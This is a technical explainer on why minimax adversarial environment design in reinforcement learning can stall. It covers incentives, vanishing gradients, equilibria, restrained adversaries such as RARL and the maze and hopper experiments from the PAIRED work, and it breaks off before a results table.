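# Why minimax training against adversarial environments can stall, and what is done about it

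## What does it mean to train an agent against an adversary that builds its environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Usually a person designs the environment. In adversarial environment design, a second program, the adversary, builds the environment or picks it from a set, and the agent in training practises on it. This report calls that agent the learner; papers also use "protagonist" or "student". An adversary can produce situations that no designer thought of, and a learner that has practised on them should cope better with surprises. How well this works depends on the adversary's own reward. The simplest arrangement rewards the adversary only for lowering the learner's score, so an impossible task earns it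 at least as much reward as an instructive one. Training can then stall, meaning that it continues but the learner stops learning to solve harder tasks.

### How the learner learns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard picture. The agent receives an observation, its *policy* turns what it has observed so far into an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. A policy may assign a probability to each action instead of naming one. A run from start to finish is an episode. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner's aim is a policy π with a high expected return:

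U(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

In the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network, and training means changing its weights w. Policy-gradient methods do this directly from experience. One of the earliest, REINFORCE, runs an episode with the current policy and records the state s and the action a at each step k. It then adds up the discounted rewards from that step to the end, a sum written G, and moves the weights:

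w ← w + η · Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ · Gₖ · ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The gradient term is the direction in which a small change of the weights makes the action just taken more probable. G multiplies this term, and η sets the size of the step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that actions that led to high returns become more probable and actions that led to low returns become less probable. When rewards are never negative, the update doesn't directly lower the probability of a low-return action, because a positive G always pushes the probability of the action taken upward. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from G, typically an estimate of the expected return from that state, so that an action is made more probable only if it did better than expected.

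An episode without any reward has G = 0 at every step, so plain REINFORCE learns nothing from it. The same is true with a baseline once the baseline has settled at zero. The gradient is also only a local direction (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026), and following it does not guarantee the best policy overall.

### Levels and underspecified environments

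The standard example is a maze. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles inside it. The designer fixes how the agent moves, what it sees (a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it faces) and what earns a reward (reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner). The positions of the start, the goal and the inner walls are left open. These are the *free parameters*, and an environment that has them is an *underspecified environment*.

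A *level* is the environment produced by setting all the free parameters, in this case one maze with every wall, the start and the goal in place. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise defines a level as the fully defined environment for one setting θ of the free parameters. Even a small maze has a great many levels. The start and the goal alone allow 169 × 168 = 28,392 placements, before adding up to 50 walls. Some of these levels are unsolvable by any policy because walls close the goal off completely.

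Formally, a single level is a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, a reward function, and observations that may reveal only part of the state. The underspecified version adds Θ, the set of possible parameter settings. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) gives grid size as an example of a parameter, and Dennis and colleagues also allow parameters that change within an episode, such as extra forces on a simulated robot at each time step. A single policy has to play every level, and U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ.

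### Three ways of choosing levels

Someone or something must now choose which levels the learner trains on. Dennis and colleagues called this problem unsupervised environment design. In general terms, they defined a method for choosing levels as a rule Λ that maps the learner's current policy to a probability distribution over levels. They compared three such rules.

*Domain randomisation* draws levels uniformly at random:

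Λ(π) = the uniform distribution over Θ

The policy π does not appear on the right-hand side, so the learner's progress does not affect which environments come next. In the maze, this means placing the start, goal and walls at random coordinates. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) both describe this method as an adversary for which every level has the same value. This description is useful because it makes random sampling a special case of the game between learner and adversary.

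The *minimax objective* rewards the adversary with the negative of the learner's expected return, −U(π, θ). A perfect adversary of this kind would pick

Λ(π) = the θ that minimises U(π, θ)

while the learner looks for the policy whose worst level is least bad, max over π of min over θ of U(π, θ). In practice nobody searches all the mazes for the minimum. The adversary is a neural network too. In the maze experiment it places the start, then the goal, then the walls one by one, and learns by reinforcement from the learner's failures.

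The remaining rule uses *regret*, the gap between the best score achievable on a level and the score the learner gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where π* is the best policy for that particular level. The adversary looks for the θ that maximises this gap. An unsolvable level has no gap, since the best policy fails there as well, and neither does a level the learner has already mastered. A *minimax regret policy* is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

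For regret, the formal rule Λ that Dennis and colleagues define mixes the regret-maximising level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the policy. The mixing is needed because Λ has to rank policies by their expected return on the levels it supplies, and a policy's return on its highest-regret level is not the same as its regret. They set the proportions so that the policies with the highest expected return under the mixture are exactly the minimax regret policies. To follow the experiments, it is enough to think of the adversary as seeking the level with the most regret.

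Unlike the other two rules, regret can't be computed exactly without the best policy for each level, which is normally unavailable. Researchers therefore estimate it. Dennis and colleagues used the score of a second agent, the antagonist, in place of the best achievable score.

Both kinds of adversary play a zero-sum game with the learner, in which one side gains what the other loses. Such a game can settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Beukman and colleagues note that if regret is the payoff, the learner's policy at equilibrium is a minimax regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) adds that, under certain conditions on the rewards, this policy must be able to solve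 every solvable level. These results describe the equilibrium, but training may never reach it. Murphy warns that policy-gradient learning does not always converge when several agents learn at once.

### The decision rules behind them

Each of the three ways of choosing levels corresponds to an older rule in decision theory for choosing between options without any idea how probable the possible states of the world are. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls such choices decisions under ignorance. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the axioms behind the rival rules, and Dennis and colleagues adopted his terms. Here, the options are policies and the states of the world are levels.

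| How the levels are chosen | Decision rule | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Treat all states as equally probable and maximise the expected payoff |
| To minimise the learner's return | Maximin (Wald) | Take the option whose worst payoff is highest |
| To maximise the learner's regret | Minimax regret (Savage) | Take the option whose largest regret is smallest |

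The attributions are customary. Sinn (1980) credits minimax regret to both Niehans, in 1948, and Savage, in 1951. Here "minimax" and "maximin" describe the same contest, with "minimax" counting losses and "maximin" counting gains.

Dennis and colleagues prove that, for finite environments, nearly any sensible ranking of policies amounts to maximising expected return under some rule Λ for choosing levels. A sensible ranking only has to put one policy above another if its worst outcome beats the other's best, and treat policies with the same certain outcome as equal.

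They also give two small payoff tables in which maximin and minimax regret choose different policies. One table has two levels and two policies. Policy A scores 0 on both levels. Policy B scores 100 on one level and −1 on the other, where the best possible score is 0. Maximin picks A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1, so it misses the only positive score available. Minimax regret picks B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

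The other table has five levels, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. Policy A scores 75 on every level. Each of five other policies scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Uniform averaging ranks all five above A, with a mean of 80 against 75, although only A succeeds on every level. Minimax regret ranks A first because it is at most 25 points below the best score on any level, while each of the others is 100 points below it on one level.

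A theorem underlies these examples. Suppose that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two classes is wider than the range within either. Suppose also that a single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then minimax regret selects such a policy. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because a learner that sees only part of its maze may meet levels it cannot tell apart.

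A well-known objection to Laplace's rule, that a uniform distribution depends on how one counts the states, also applies to domain randomisation. Gustafsson gives an example with two options and two states. The first option yields 8 in one state and 2 in the other, while the second yields 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. Splitting the second state into two identical copies gives each of the three states a probability of one third. The second option then has the higher average, 5 against 4, though nothing about the world has changed.

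Mazes have the same problem. Dennis and colleagues tried a second way of encoding them, in which the program goes through the 169 tiles from top to bottom and places the start, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. A later start replaces an earlier one. If the program chooses uniformly among the four options, the start ends up in the bottom row about 98% of the time, whereas choosing the start's coordinates uniformly would put it there one time in 13.

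Gustafsson does not think this refutes Laplace's rule, since he proves that no rule can ignore such splits and also satisfy four other plausible conditions. Duplicating states does not affect maximin or minimax regret, but both violate another of his conditions, which is that an option should rank above its rival if it is never worse and sometimes better.

### What a curriculum adds

A *curriculum* is an order of training tasks, normally from easy to hard, that keeps pace with the learner's ability. It can help because policy gradient methods learn from the rewards an agent receives. An agent early in training almost never reaches the goal of a long maze, so it almost never gets a reward. It sometimes reaches the goal in a short maze, and what it learns there may help it solve a slightly longer one.

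Random levels provide no such sequence, and they can leave out whole skills. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) shows an agent that trained on many random mazes and then failed in a simple layout of four rooms because it had not learned to walk around walls. Random placement could have produced that layout, but scattered blocks seldom line up into a wall, so the agent had too little practice. This tested *zero-shot transfer*, which is performance on levels the agent has not trained on. Writing a curriculum by hand takes effort and some foresight about what the learner will find hard, whereas an adversary might produce one automatically.

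### Four levels as a running example

A toy case makes it possible to compare the ways of choosing levels by arithmetic. Let the reward be 1 for solving a level and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so that expected return on a level is simply the learner's success rate p there. There are four levels, and at some moment in training the rates look like this:

| Level | Learner's success rate | Best possible success rate |
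|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hard | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 |

The learner scores zero on both Hard and Impossible. The two environments differ only in the last column, so a system that observes only the learner's score cannot distinguish them.

Domain randomisation gives each level a quarter of the attempts. The mean success rate is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.3, so 100 attempts produce 30 successes on average, 22.5 from Easy and 7.5 from Medium. The 50 attempts on Hard and Impossible earn no reward. The split doesn't change as the learner improves, so a quarter of its training still goes to Easy even once it solves that level every time, and a quarter always goes to Impossible.

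## Why does a minimax adversary have no reason to keep the learner improving?

The usual explanation of the stall contains three separate claims. The incentive claim is that a minimax adversary earns no extra reward for a level the learner can learn from. The signal claim is that a learner that fails every attempt gets no information about how to change. The equilibrium claim is that, if some level defeats every policy, even a perfect solution of the game does not distinguish a good learner from a bad one. These claims need different assumptions, so they should be derived separately.

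### Incentive: what the adversary earns

Under the minimax objective, the adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's expected return. In the running example, this reward is −0.9 for Easy, −0.3 for Medium, and 0 for both Hard and Impossible. Training makes the adversary more likely to build the levels that have given it the highest reward, so it moves towards Hard and Impossible and away from the two levels that the learner sometimes solves.

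Hard and Impossible initially give the adversary the same payoff, so half of the levels might still be Hard. The tie breaks as soon as the learner makes progress. If it begins to solve Hard once in 100 attempts, the adversary's payoff for Hard falls to −0.01 while Impossible still gives 0, and further training shifts the adversary towards Impossible. Likewise, if practice on Medium raises the learner's success rate from 0.3 to 0.5, the adversary's payoff there drops by 0.2. The adversary therefore gets no extra payoff for choosing a level the learner can learn from, and its payoff on that level falls once the learner improves.

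Dennis and colleagues write that minimax adversaries have no incentive to guide the agent's learning. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, where an adversary assembles practice websites from ready-made parts such as forms and shopping carts. They expect a minimax adversary to build the hardest possible site, regardless of the agent's skill.

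Every minimax adversary is rewarded according to the learner's current score, with no term for how that score will change. The adversary therefore has no incentive to keep the learner improving, even when all the levels are solvable. This may not harm training, because the lowest-scoring level available may happen to be one that teaches the learner something.

### Signal: what the learner receives

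Fix one level, and let P(τ) be the probability that the learner, with its current weights, produces the episode τ. Let R(τ) be the return of that episode. The expected return is the sum of P(τ)·R(τ) over all episodes, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇U = Σ R(τ) · ∇P(τ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ) ]

The right-hand form is the one that REINFORCE estimates from sampled episodes. Now suppose that every episode the learner can produce has the same return c. The constant moves outside the sum:

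∇U = c · Σ ∇P(τ) = c · ∇ Σ P(τ) = c · ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The result is the same for any value of c, so a level that the learner always solves equally well is as uninformative as one that it always fails.

When c is not zero, the estimate from a single episode is usually not zero either, so it pushes the weights in an arbitrary direction. These pushes cancel on average. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that a baseline changes the variance of the estimate without adding bias, so a baseline can remove this noise but can't create a signal.

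The gradient on Impossible is zero for every policy, and on Hard it is zero as long as the success rate is exactly 0. A neural network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so the true rate on a hard but solvable level is more likely to be a tiny positive number, but this helps very little. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study a chain of H + 2 states with the goal at the far end and four actions. They prove that if the policy chooses the action that leads towards the goal less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4 once the chain is long enough. For H = 1000 that is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy's return is at least 125 below the best possible. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so using them as well would not get the policy unstuck.

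Agarwal and colleagues limit this result to methods that follow the policy gradient. Algorithms that seek out unvisited states can solve the same chain with a reasonable number of samples. Such a learner could still make progress on Hard, though not on Impossible.

A similar bound exists for language models. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for one input satisfies

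‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · g · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output, g measures how strongly the weights affect the network's outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, σ is the square root of p(1 − p). That gives 0.46 for Medium, about 0.03 for a level that the learner solves once in a thousand attempts, and 0 for one that it never solves. The same limit applies at the start of each round of PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm with which Dennis and colleagues trained their maze agents.

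Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in practice. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, they found many inputs on which the model's answers all earned nearly the same poor reward, and reinforcement learning improved those answers little. A higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not adequately fix this, but a short phase of imitation did. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached with demonstrations for all of them. The demonstrations gave the model information that the reward did not, and a minimax adversary does not provide such information.

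A learner whose gradient is zero on some levels can still learn from others. Under domain randomisation, the half of its attempts that go to Hard and Impossible produce no gradient, but attempts at Easy and Medium still update its weights. Minimax training stalls because some levels give the learner no gradient and the adversary's reward leads it to concentrate the learner's attempts on exactly those levels.

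At that point the adversary stops learning as well. Every level it now builds gives it a payoff of 0, so its policy gradient is also zero, by the derivation above. If it builds Medium by chance, the payoff of −0.3 is below its average, so training makes Medium even rarer.

The claim that a learner gets no signal when it always fails also assumes that all failures earn the same return, which isn't true in many robot tasks. A simulated walker rewarded for forward progress gets a higher return the later it falls, so it can learn even if it never stays upright. Conversely, returns may differ so little that learning is very slow. Gur and colleagues describe a shopping page where only one of many elements leads to the page the agent needs. An agent exploring that page mostly collects small penalties within a narrow range.

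### Equilibrium: what a perfect solution would select

Suppose that someone could avoid all these difficulties of training and solve the game exactly. Let m be the lowest possible return, and let θ₀ be a level on which every policy scores m. Then for every policy π

min over θ of U(π, θ) = m

because θ₀ already gives m and no level gives less. The maximin rule ranks policies by this number alone, and the number is the same for all of them. A policy that walks into a wall for the whole episode is therefore as good, by this standard, as one that solves every solvable maze. Each of them forms a Nash equilibrium with θ₀, since the learner cannot raise its score on that level and the adversary cannot lower it.

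Letting the adversary mix several levels doesn't help. The value of the game is m, so at equilibrium no policy can average more than m against the adversary's mix. No level gives a score below m, so every policy must score exactly m on every level in the mix. In the running example, Impossible is the only level where no policy can beat this minimum, so it is the only level the adversary builds at equilibrium.

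An exact tie like this is a special case. Most environments penalise time, effort or falling, so some policies score higher than others even on an unsolvable level, and these are often the wrong ones. In the smaller payoff table from Dennis and colleagues, for example, maximin ranks policy A (0 on both levels) above policy B (100 and −1). Neither policy can succeed on the second level, and the two would tie if B did not lose a single point there.

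The full game gives the same answer. If the learner plays B with probability q, it scores 100q on the first level and −q on the second. Its worst-case score is therefore −q, which is highest at q = 0. If the adversary builds the first level with probability x, B averages 101x − 1, so A remains the learner's best reply as long as x is at most 1/101. At equilibrium, the adversary builds the unsolvable level at least 100 times out of 101. Training on this level does produce a gradient towards A, because B scores −1 and A scores 0. This is worse than a stall, because training works as intended but produces a learner that doesn't try to solve levels.

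*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) presents environments in which this happens. In the simplest, a theoretical game, the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The learner decides whether to try to fetch the bowl and is penalized if it tries and fails. In every Nash equilibrium, the learner never tries.

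Lava World is a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal that the learner cannot see, possibly in the lava. The learner loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. If the goal is always in the lava, the learner loses 20 points by searching the platform and about 15 by jumping, so jumping is the correct response. The minimax learner jumped. A learner trained with domain randomisation also jumped, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

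To get these results, Lanier and colleagues built growing populations of policies and levels and repeatedly computed an equilibrium among the members, rather than training two neural networks against each other. The failure therefore comes from the solution of the minimax game, not from something that went wrong while training toward it.

They also tested a fix in which a designer sets a threshold and the adversary receives a large penalty whenever it builds a level on which no policy could reach that threshold. In the cabinet game, the adversary then puts the bowl in the cabinet that is hard to reach but open, and the learner always tries. The penalty also gave the best worst-case scores on solvable levels in Lava World and in three simulated walking and running tasks, where the plain minimax adversary chose forces that made progress virtually impossible. The drawbacks are that someone must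 choose the threshold and that the method must train a separate agent on each candidate level to find out what is achievable.

### When the argument applies

The stall requires both that some levels are unsolvable or far too hard for the current learner and that the adversary is free to build them. A smaller version of the running example shows what each condition contributes. The table assumes that a single policy can solve every solvable level.

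| Levels the adversary can build | What it builds now | Learner's gradient there | Policies that a perfect solution selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Medium | Medium | Not zero | Those that solve both |
| Easy, Medium, Hard | Hard | Zero | Those that solve all three |
| All four | Hard or Impossible | Zero | Every policy |

With only Easy and Medium available, the minimax adversary trains the learner reasonably well. It chooses Medium until the learner's success rate there passes its success rate on Easy, then chooses whichever level the learner is weaker on. Adding Hard is enough to stop training, even though every level is solvable and the game has a sensible solution. Training can therefore stall without unsolvable levels, but the equilibrium claim requires them and fails in the middle row.

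Besides excluding impossible levels, a limit on the adversary therefore has to keep it to levels on which the learner's results still vary, and those levels change as the learner improves.

### Adversaries with limited force

The best-known success of minimax training came from a setting with such a limit. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues wanted to train controllers for simulated robots that would keep working despite differences between the simulator and the real world. They reasoned that an error in the simulated mass or friction acts on the robot like an extra force. Their adversary therefore applies forces to chosen points of the body, such as the feet, at every time step, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between updating the controller for some iterations against a fixed adversary and updating the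 adversary against a fixed controller.

The method, known as RARL, has a setting for the adversary's maximum force, and a value of zero gives ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an "unreasonably strong adversary" can always prevent success. When Dennis and colleagues later let an adversary reach the robot's full strength on one of the same tasks, the robot's reward fell to zero.

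Within the limit, the method worked. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task and compared the best ones with the best from ordinary training, with no adversary present in the test:

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
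| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

That is a gain of 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and almost none on the other tasks. Averaged over all 50 controllers, RARL scored higher on the four harder tasks. The more important test changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground after training. The RARL controllers kept more of their score, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they did better for most combinations of mass and friction, even though they had trained only with the standard values.

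None of this contradicts the claim about incentives. The adversary in RARL has the same reward as the one that builds closed-off mazes, and it still gets no reward for teaching the learner. But it can only apply limited pushes, which leave the task solvable, and a robot that stumbles still collects varying amounts of reward.

### Small and large uncertainty sets

Robust Markov decision processes are the older, exact counterpart of this approach. The designer specifies, for every state s and action a, an *uncertainty set* B(s, a) of possible probabilities for what happens next, and looks for the policy that does best if the worst member of each set is always the true one. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate the standard algorithm, robust value iteration. It repeats one update for the value Q of every state and action:

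Q(s, a) ← min over P in B(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

For any fixed P, this update multiplies the difference between two value tables by at most γ, and taking the minimum over P preserves that property. The values therefore converge to a single solution. With γ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the initial error remains after 50 rounds. The algorithm uses the probabilities directly instead of relying on a lucky episode, so the signal problem does not arise.

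The equilibrium problem arises, and it depends on the size of the sets. In a toy case, a route across a bridge gives a reward of 1 and has four risky steps, while a detour gives 0.9 and has one. Without an adversary, the learner never falls. The adversary can raise the chance of falling at each risky step to ε, and a fall gives a reward of 0.

| ε | Bridge, worst case | Detour, worst case | Robust choice |
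|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Bridge |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.81 | Detour |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Either |

A small uncertainty set makes the policy sensibly cautious. Schott and colleagues explain that with a large enough set, the worst case destroys the reward signal, and every action in every state has the same minimal value. They also show an intermediate stage in a grid with one rewarding goal and several penalty cells, where a fairly large set made robust value iteration so pessimistic that its policy avoided the path to the goal.

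### Newer ways of restraining the adversary

Much of the 2026 work on limiting the adversary starts from the same diagnosis. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that unconstrained adversaries tend to exploit weaknesses in the learning process more than weaknesses in the policy. Stronger attacks in states where the learner was already at high risk severely destabilised training, and the proposed method adjusts the adversarial pressure according to the learner's risk.

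Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change the objective so that the adversary maximises the cost it causes divided by the squared size of its disturbances. If it doubles their size, the cost must more than quadruple for the ratio to rise. The direction of the controller's update stays the same, so the change affects the controller only through the disturbances the controller meets in training.

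They compared the restrained adversary with RARL under the same maximum force, using 20 training runs per method. One task was to balance a double pendulum on a cart, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty. Under a constant test force of 4, learners trained against the restrained adversary had an average cost of 2.63 and fell in 8% of episodes. RARL had the lowest cost among the alternatives, at 5.13, and every alternative in the main comparison fell in at least 54% of episodes. At a force of 6, beyond anything in training, the costs were closer, at 7.29 against 8.01.

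For forces up to 2, training with random pushes gave lower costs than training with RARL's learned adversary. In this case, limiting the minimax adversary's force was not enough on its own to make it better than random pushes, at least under mild disturbances.

On a single pendulum, where a fall does not end the episode, RARL instead had a lower average cost than the ratio method. It averaged 0.59 against 1.91 without any test force, and 28.48 against 34.14 under the largest one, though neither difference was statistically significant. Ordinary training without an adversary scored about the same as RARL. Lee and Lee conclude that restraining the adversary helps most where it could otherwise push the controller into an unrecoverable fall, which fits the conditions above. However, two small pendulum tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

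Another approach regularises the learner without changing the adversary. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives upper bounds on the gap between a policy's normal and worst-case performance, and treats robustness as a constraint on training. The penalty weight then adjusts along with the policy, so nobody has to fix it in advance.

Schott and colleagues limit the adversary by what it must leave achievable. An attack is admissible in a given state only if

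value under attack ≥ worst value + α · (normal value − worst value)

where each value belongs to the best policy for those conditions. If a state is worth 100 undisturbed and 0 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 means that a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to get 60. The rule permits strong attacks on open ground and only weak ones on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. With any α above zero, an attack cannot remove all the reward that was there to be had.

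The rule was tested on HalfCheetah with an adversary that distorts what the robot observes. Training started from a controller that already ran well and continued for another 30 million steps. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 produced controllers that performed well across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. Controllers trained against a constant strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Training against random strengths gave protection over a wider range than a constant strength did, but protected less well than α = 0.6. The experiment covered only one robot, with three runs per setting, and doesn't show whether the rule would help an untrained learner.

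The rule also requires the value of the best policy under each attack, which the plain minimax objective never uses. Schott and colleagues can't compute this value for a neural network, so they use a slightly lagged copy of the learner in place of the best policy. The limit on the adversary then depends on what the learner could recently achieve, and it loosens as the learner gets better.

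## What did experiments with minimax adversaries find?

Few experiments have trained a learner against an unrestrained minimax adversary and reported the outcome. In the best known, a 2020 maze comparison by Dennis and colleagues, the mazes that the minimax learner could solve stopped getting longer at about the length reached by learners trained on random mazes. In most later tests, minimax learners did far worse than learners trained on random levels.

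### The maze experiment of 2020

The adversary sees the whole 15 by 15 grid, the current step number, and a random vector that lets it vary its designs. After placing the start and the goal, it has 50 turns and places one wall on each. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. The learner sees only 5 by 5 tiles at a time, but its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it can in principle remember where it has been.

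The learner receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 · M/T for reaching the goal at step M, where T is the maximum episode length, and 0 for failing. With T = 250, a minimax adversary receives −0.96 for a maze that the learner solves in 10 steps, −0.64 for one that takes 100 steps, and 0 for one with no route to the goal. The adversary's reward is therefore higher for longer mazes but higher still for unsolvable ones, and two well-placed walls are enough to close off a goal in a corner.

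Dennis and colleagues compared their own system, PAIRED, with a minimax baseline and domain randomisation. PAIRED rewards the adversary with regret, estimated with an antagonist, and the minimax baseline is the same system without the antagonist. They trained each system five times and tracked the number of walls in each maze, the distance from start to goal, and the length of the shortest path, which counts as zero if no path exists. They also tracked the *solved path length*, which is the shortest path length of mazes that the learner has completed.

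The minimax learner's solved path length stayed similar to the randomly trained learner's, and a version of minimax training with populations of learners and adversaries did no better. Under PAIRED, both the solved path length and the shortest paths in the generated mazes grew during training. The shortest paths in the random mazes stayed within a fixed range.

### Transfer to unfamiliar mazes

The researchers tested the learners on mazes outside the training set, with ten attempts per maze for each of the five runs. All three systems handled two easy tests that only changed the number of walls, although the minimax learner was significantly worse than the others with 50 walls. The gap between PAIRED and the other systems widened as the tests became harder. The two hardest were Labyrinth, which is a spiral, and Maze, which has dead ends that force the learner to turn back.

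| Test | PAIRED | Minimax | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so the minimax learners' 10% on Labyrinth means they solved it five times, possibly all in one run. That is weak evidence that minimax training beats random training. Jaques and Dennis later wrote that only PAIRED could occasionally solve these two mazes, which does not match the 10% result.

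The transfer results and the solved path lengths come from differently tuned systems. For the path lengths, Dennis and colleagues searched over the size of the adversary's network, the randomness of its choices and several other settings, and kept the combination with the highest solved path length in the last 20% of training. For the transfer tests, they first narrowed the search to the settings that gave the adversary the highest reward, then compared a few of these on separate validation mazes. A minimax adversary's reward is highest when the learner fails most, so the first step would favour minimax runs in which the learner did worst, which may have lowered the minimax baseline's transfer scores.

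### The hopper experiment

Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, against an adversary that applied extra torque to the robot's joints at every time step. They first trained the robot for 100 iterations without an adversary. Over the next 300 iterations, they raised the limit on the adversary's torque from 0.1 to 1.0 times the robot's own strength, then continued training at that limit.

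Once the adversary reached full strength, the minimax learner's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary also lowered the robot's reward but kept the task feasible. In later tests with different masses and friction, the PAIRED learner performed better than the minimax learner, which did poorly.

This experiment tests the effect of the adversary's freedom more directly than the maze experiment, because the same learner faced a restrained adversary and then an unrestrained one. The adversary did not need to observe the robot, since its only input was the time step. No run kept the limit at a moderate level, so the experiment does not separate the effect of too much force from the effect of longer minimax training.

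### Why did minimax training level off near random training?

The curves for the minimax learner and the randomly trained one lay close together, though one might expect the minimax learner to end up well below, since its adversary seeks out levels from which it learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues do not isolate the cause, so the explanations below are inferences from the set-up.

Part of the answer may be the measure, solved path length. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calculates it from the levels that the learner solves during training. If the 2020 experiment did likewise, the result depends on which mazes the learner receives as well as on its ability. Two random tiles in a 13 by 13 square are on average 26/3, or about 8.7, steps apart, and scattered walls lengthen the route a little. Even a perfect learner would therefore have a solved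 path length of only perhaps nine or ten on random mazes. The flat curve for domain randomisation would then show that the random mazes never got longer, and wouldn't show that the learner had reached its limit.

Counting only solved mazes could also hide a decline under minimax training. Suppose that 95 of 100 mazes have no route to the goal, and that the learner solves the other five, which still look random. Its solved path length would be about the same as under domain randomisation, even though 95% of its practice was useless. The two methods could therefore produce similar path lengths but very different amounts of learning.

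The adversary's starting point probably matters too. An untrained adversary chooses tiles almost at random, so the learner's first mazes resemble those of domain randomisation and can teach it basic skills. Once the adversary has learned to close off the goal, every failure earns 0 and the learner's weights hardly change, so it would keep its existing skills but gain no new ones. If so, the level at which the learner plateaus depends on how much it learns before the adversary gets good at defeating it. The minimax objective does not require that level to match the one reached with domain randomisation.

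Choosing the settings by solved path length would push in the same direction, because it favours minimax runs in which the adversary was slow to find unsolvable mazes. The researchers searched the shared settings equally for PAIRED and minimax, so the choice was fair to both. But it means the published curve shows minimax training near its best on this measure.

The result also depends on how the adversary places objects. With the tile-by-tile scheme, the average solved path length was about 2 instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained adversary is more likely to build impossible mazes under this scheme, so the learners cannot learn and the adversary gets no regret signal. Their mention of regret suggests these figures are for PAIRED, but the problem would affect minimax training too.

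The length of the mazes may also have contributed. If the adversary chooses uniformly, the last start and the last goal are on average only four tiles apart in the order of placement, usually in the bottom row, so many of its early mazes would be very short as well as badly blocked. Whatever the cause, changing only the adversary's controls altered the outcome by a factor of seven, which is a reason not to read much into the exact height of any of these curves.

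### Later tests with a minimax baseline

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues trained a new minimax baseline in ten runs of 250 million steps. They allowed at most 25 walls and gave the learner a larger view of 7 by 7 tiles. Their adversary placed the walls first and the goal and start last. The scores below are average returns on unfamiliar mazes, where 1 is the upper limit and faster solutions earn more.

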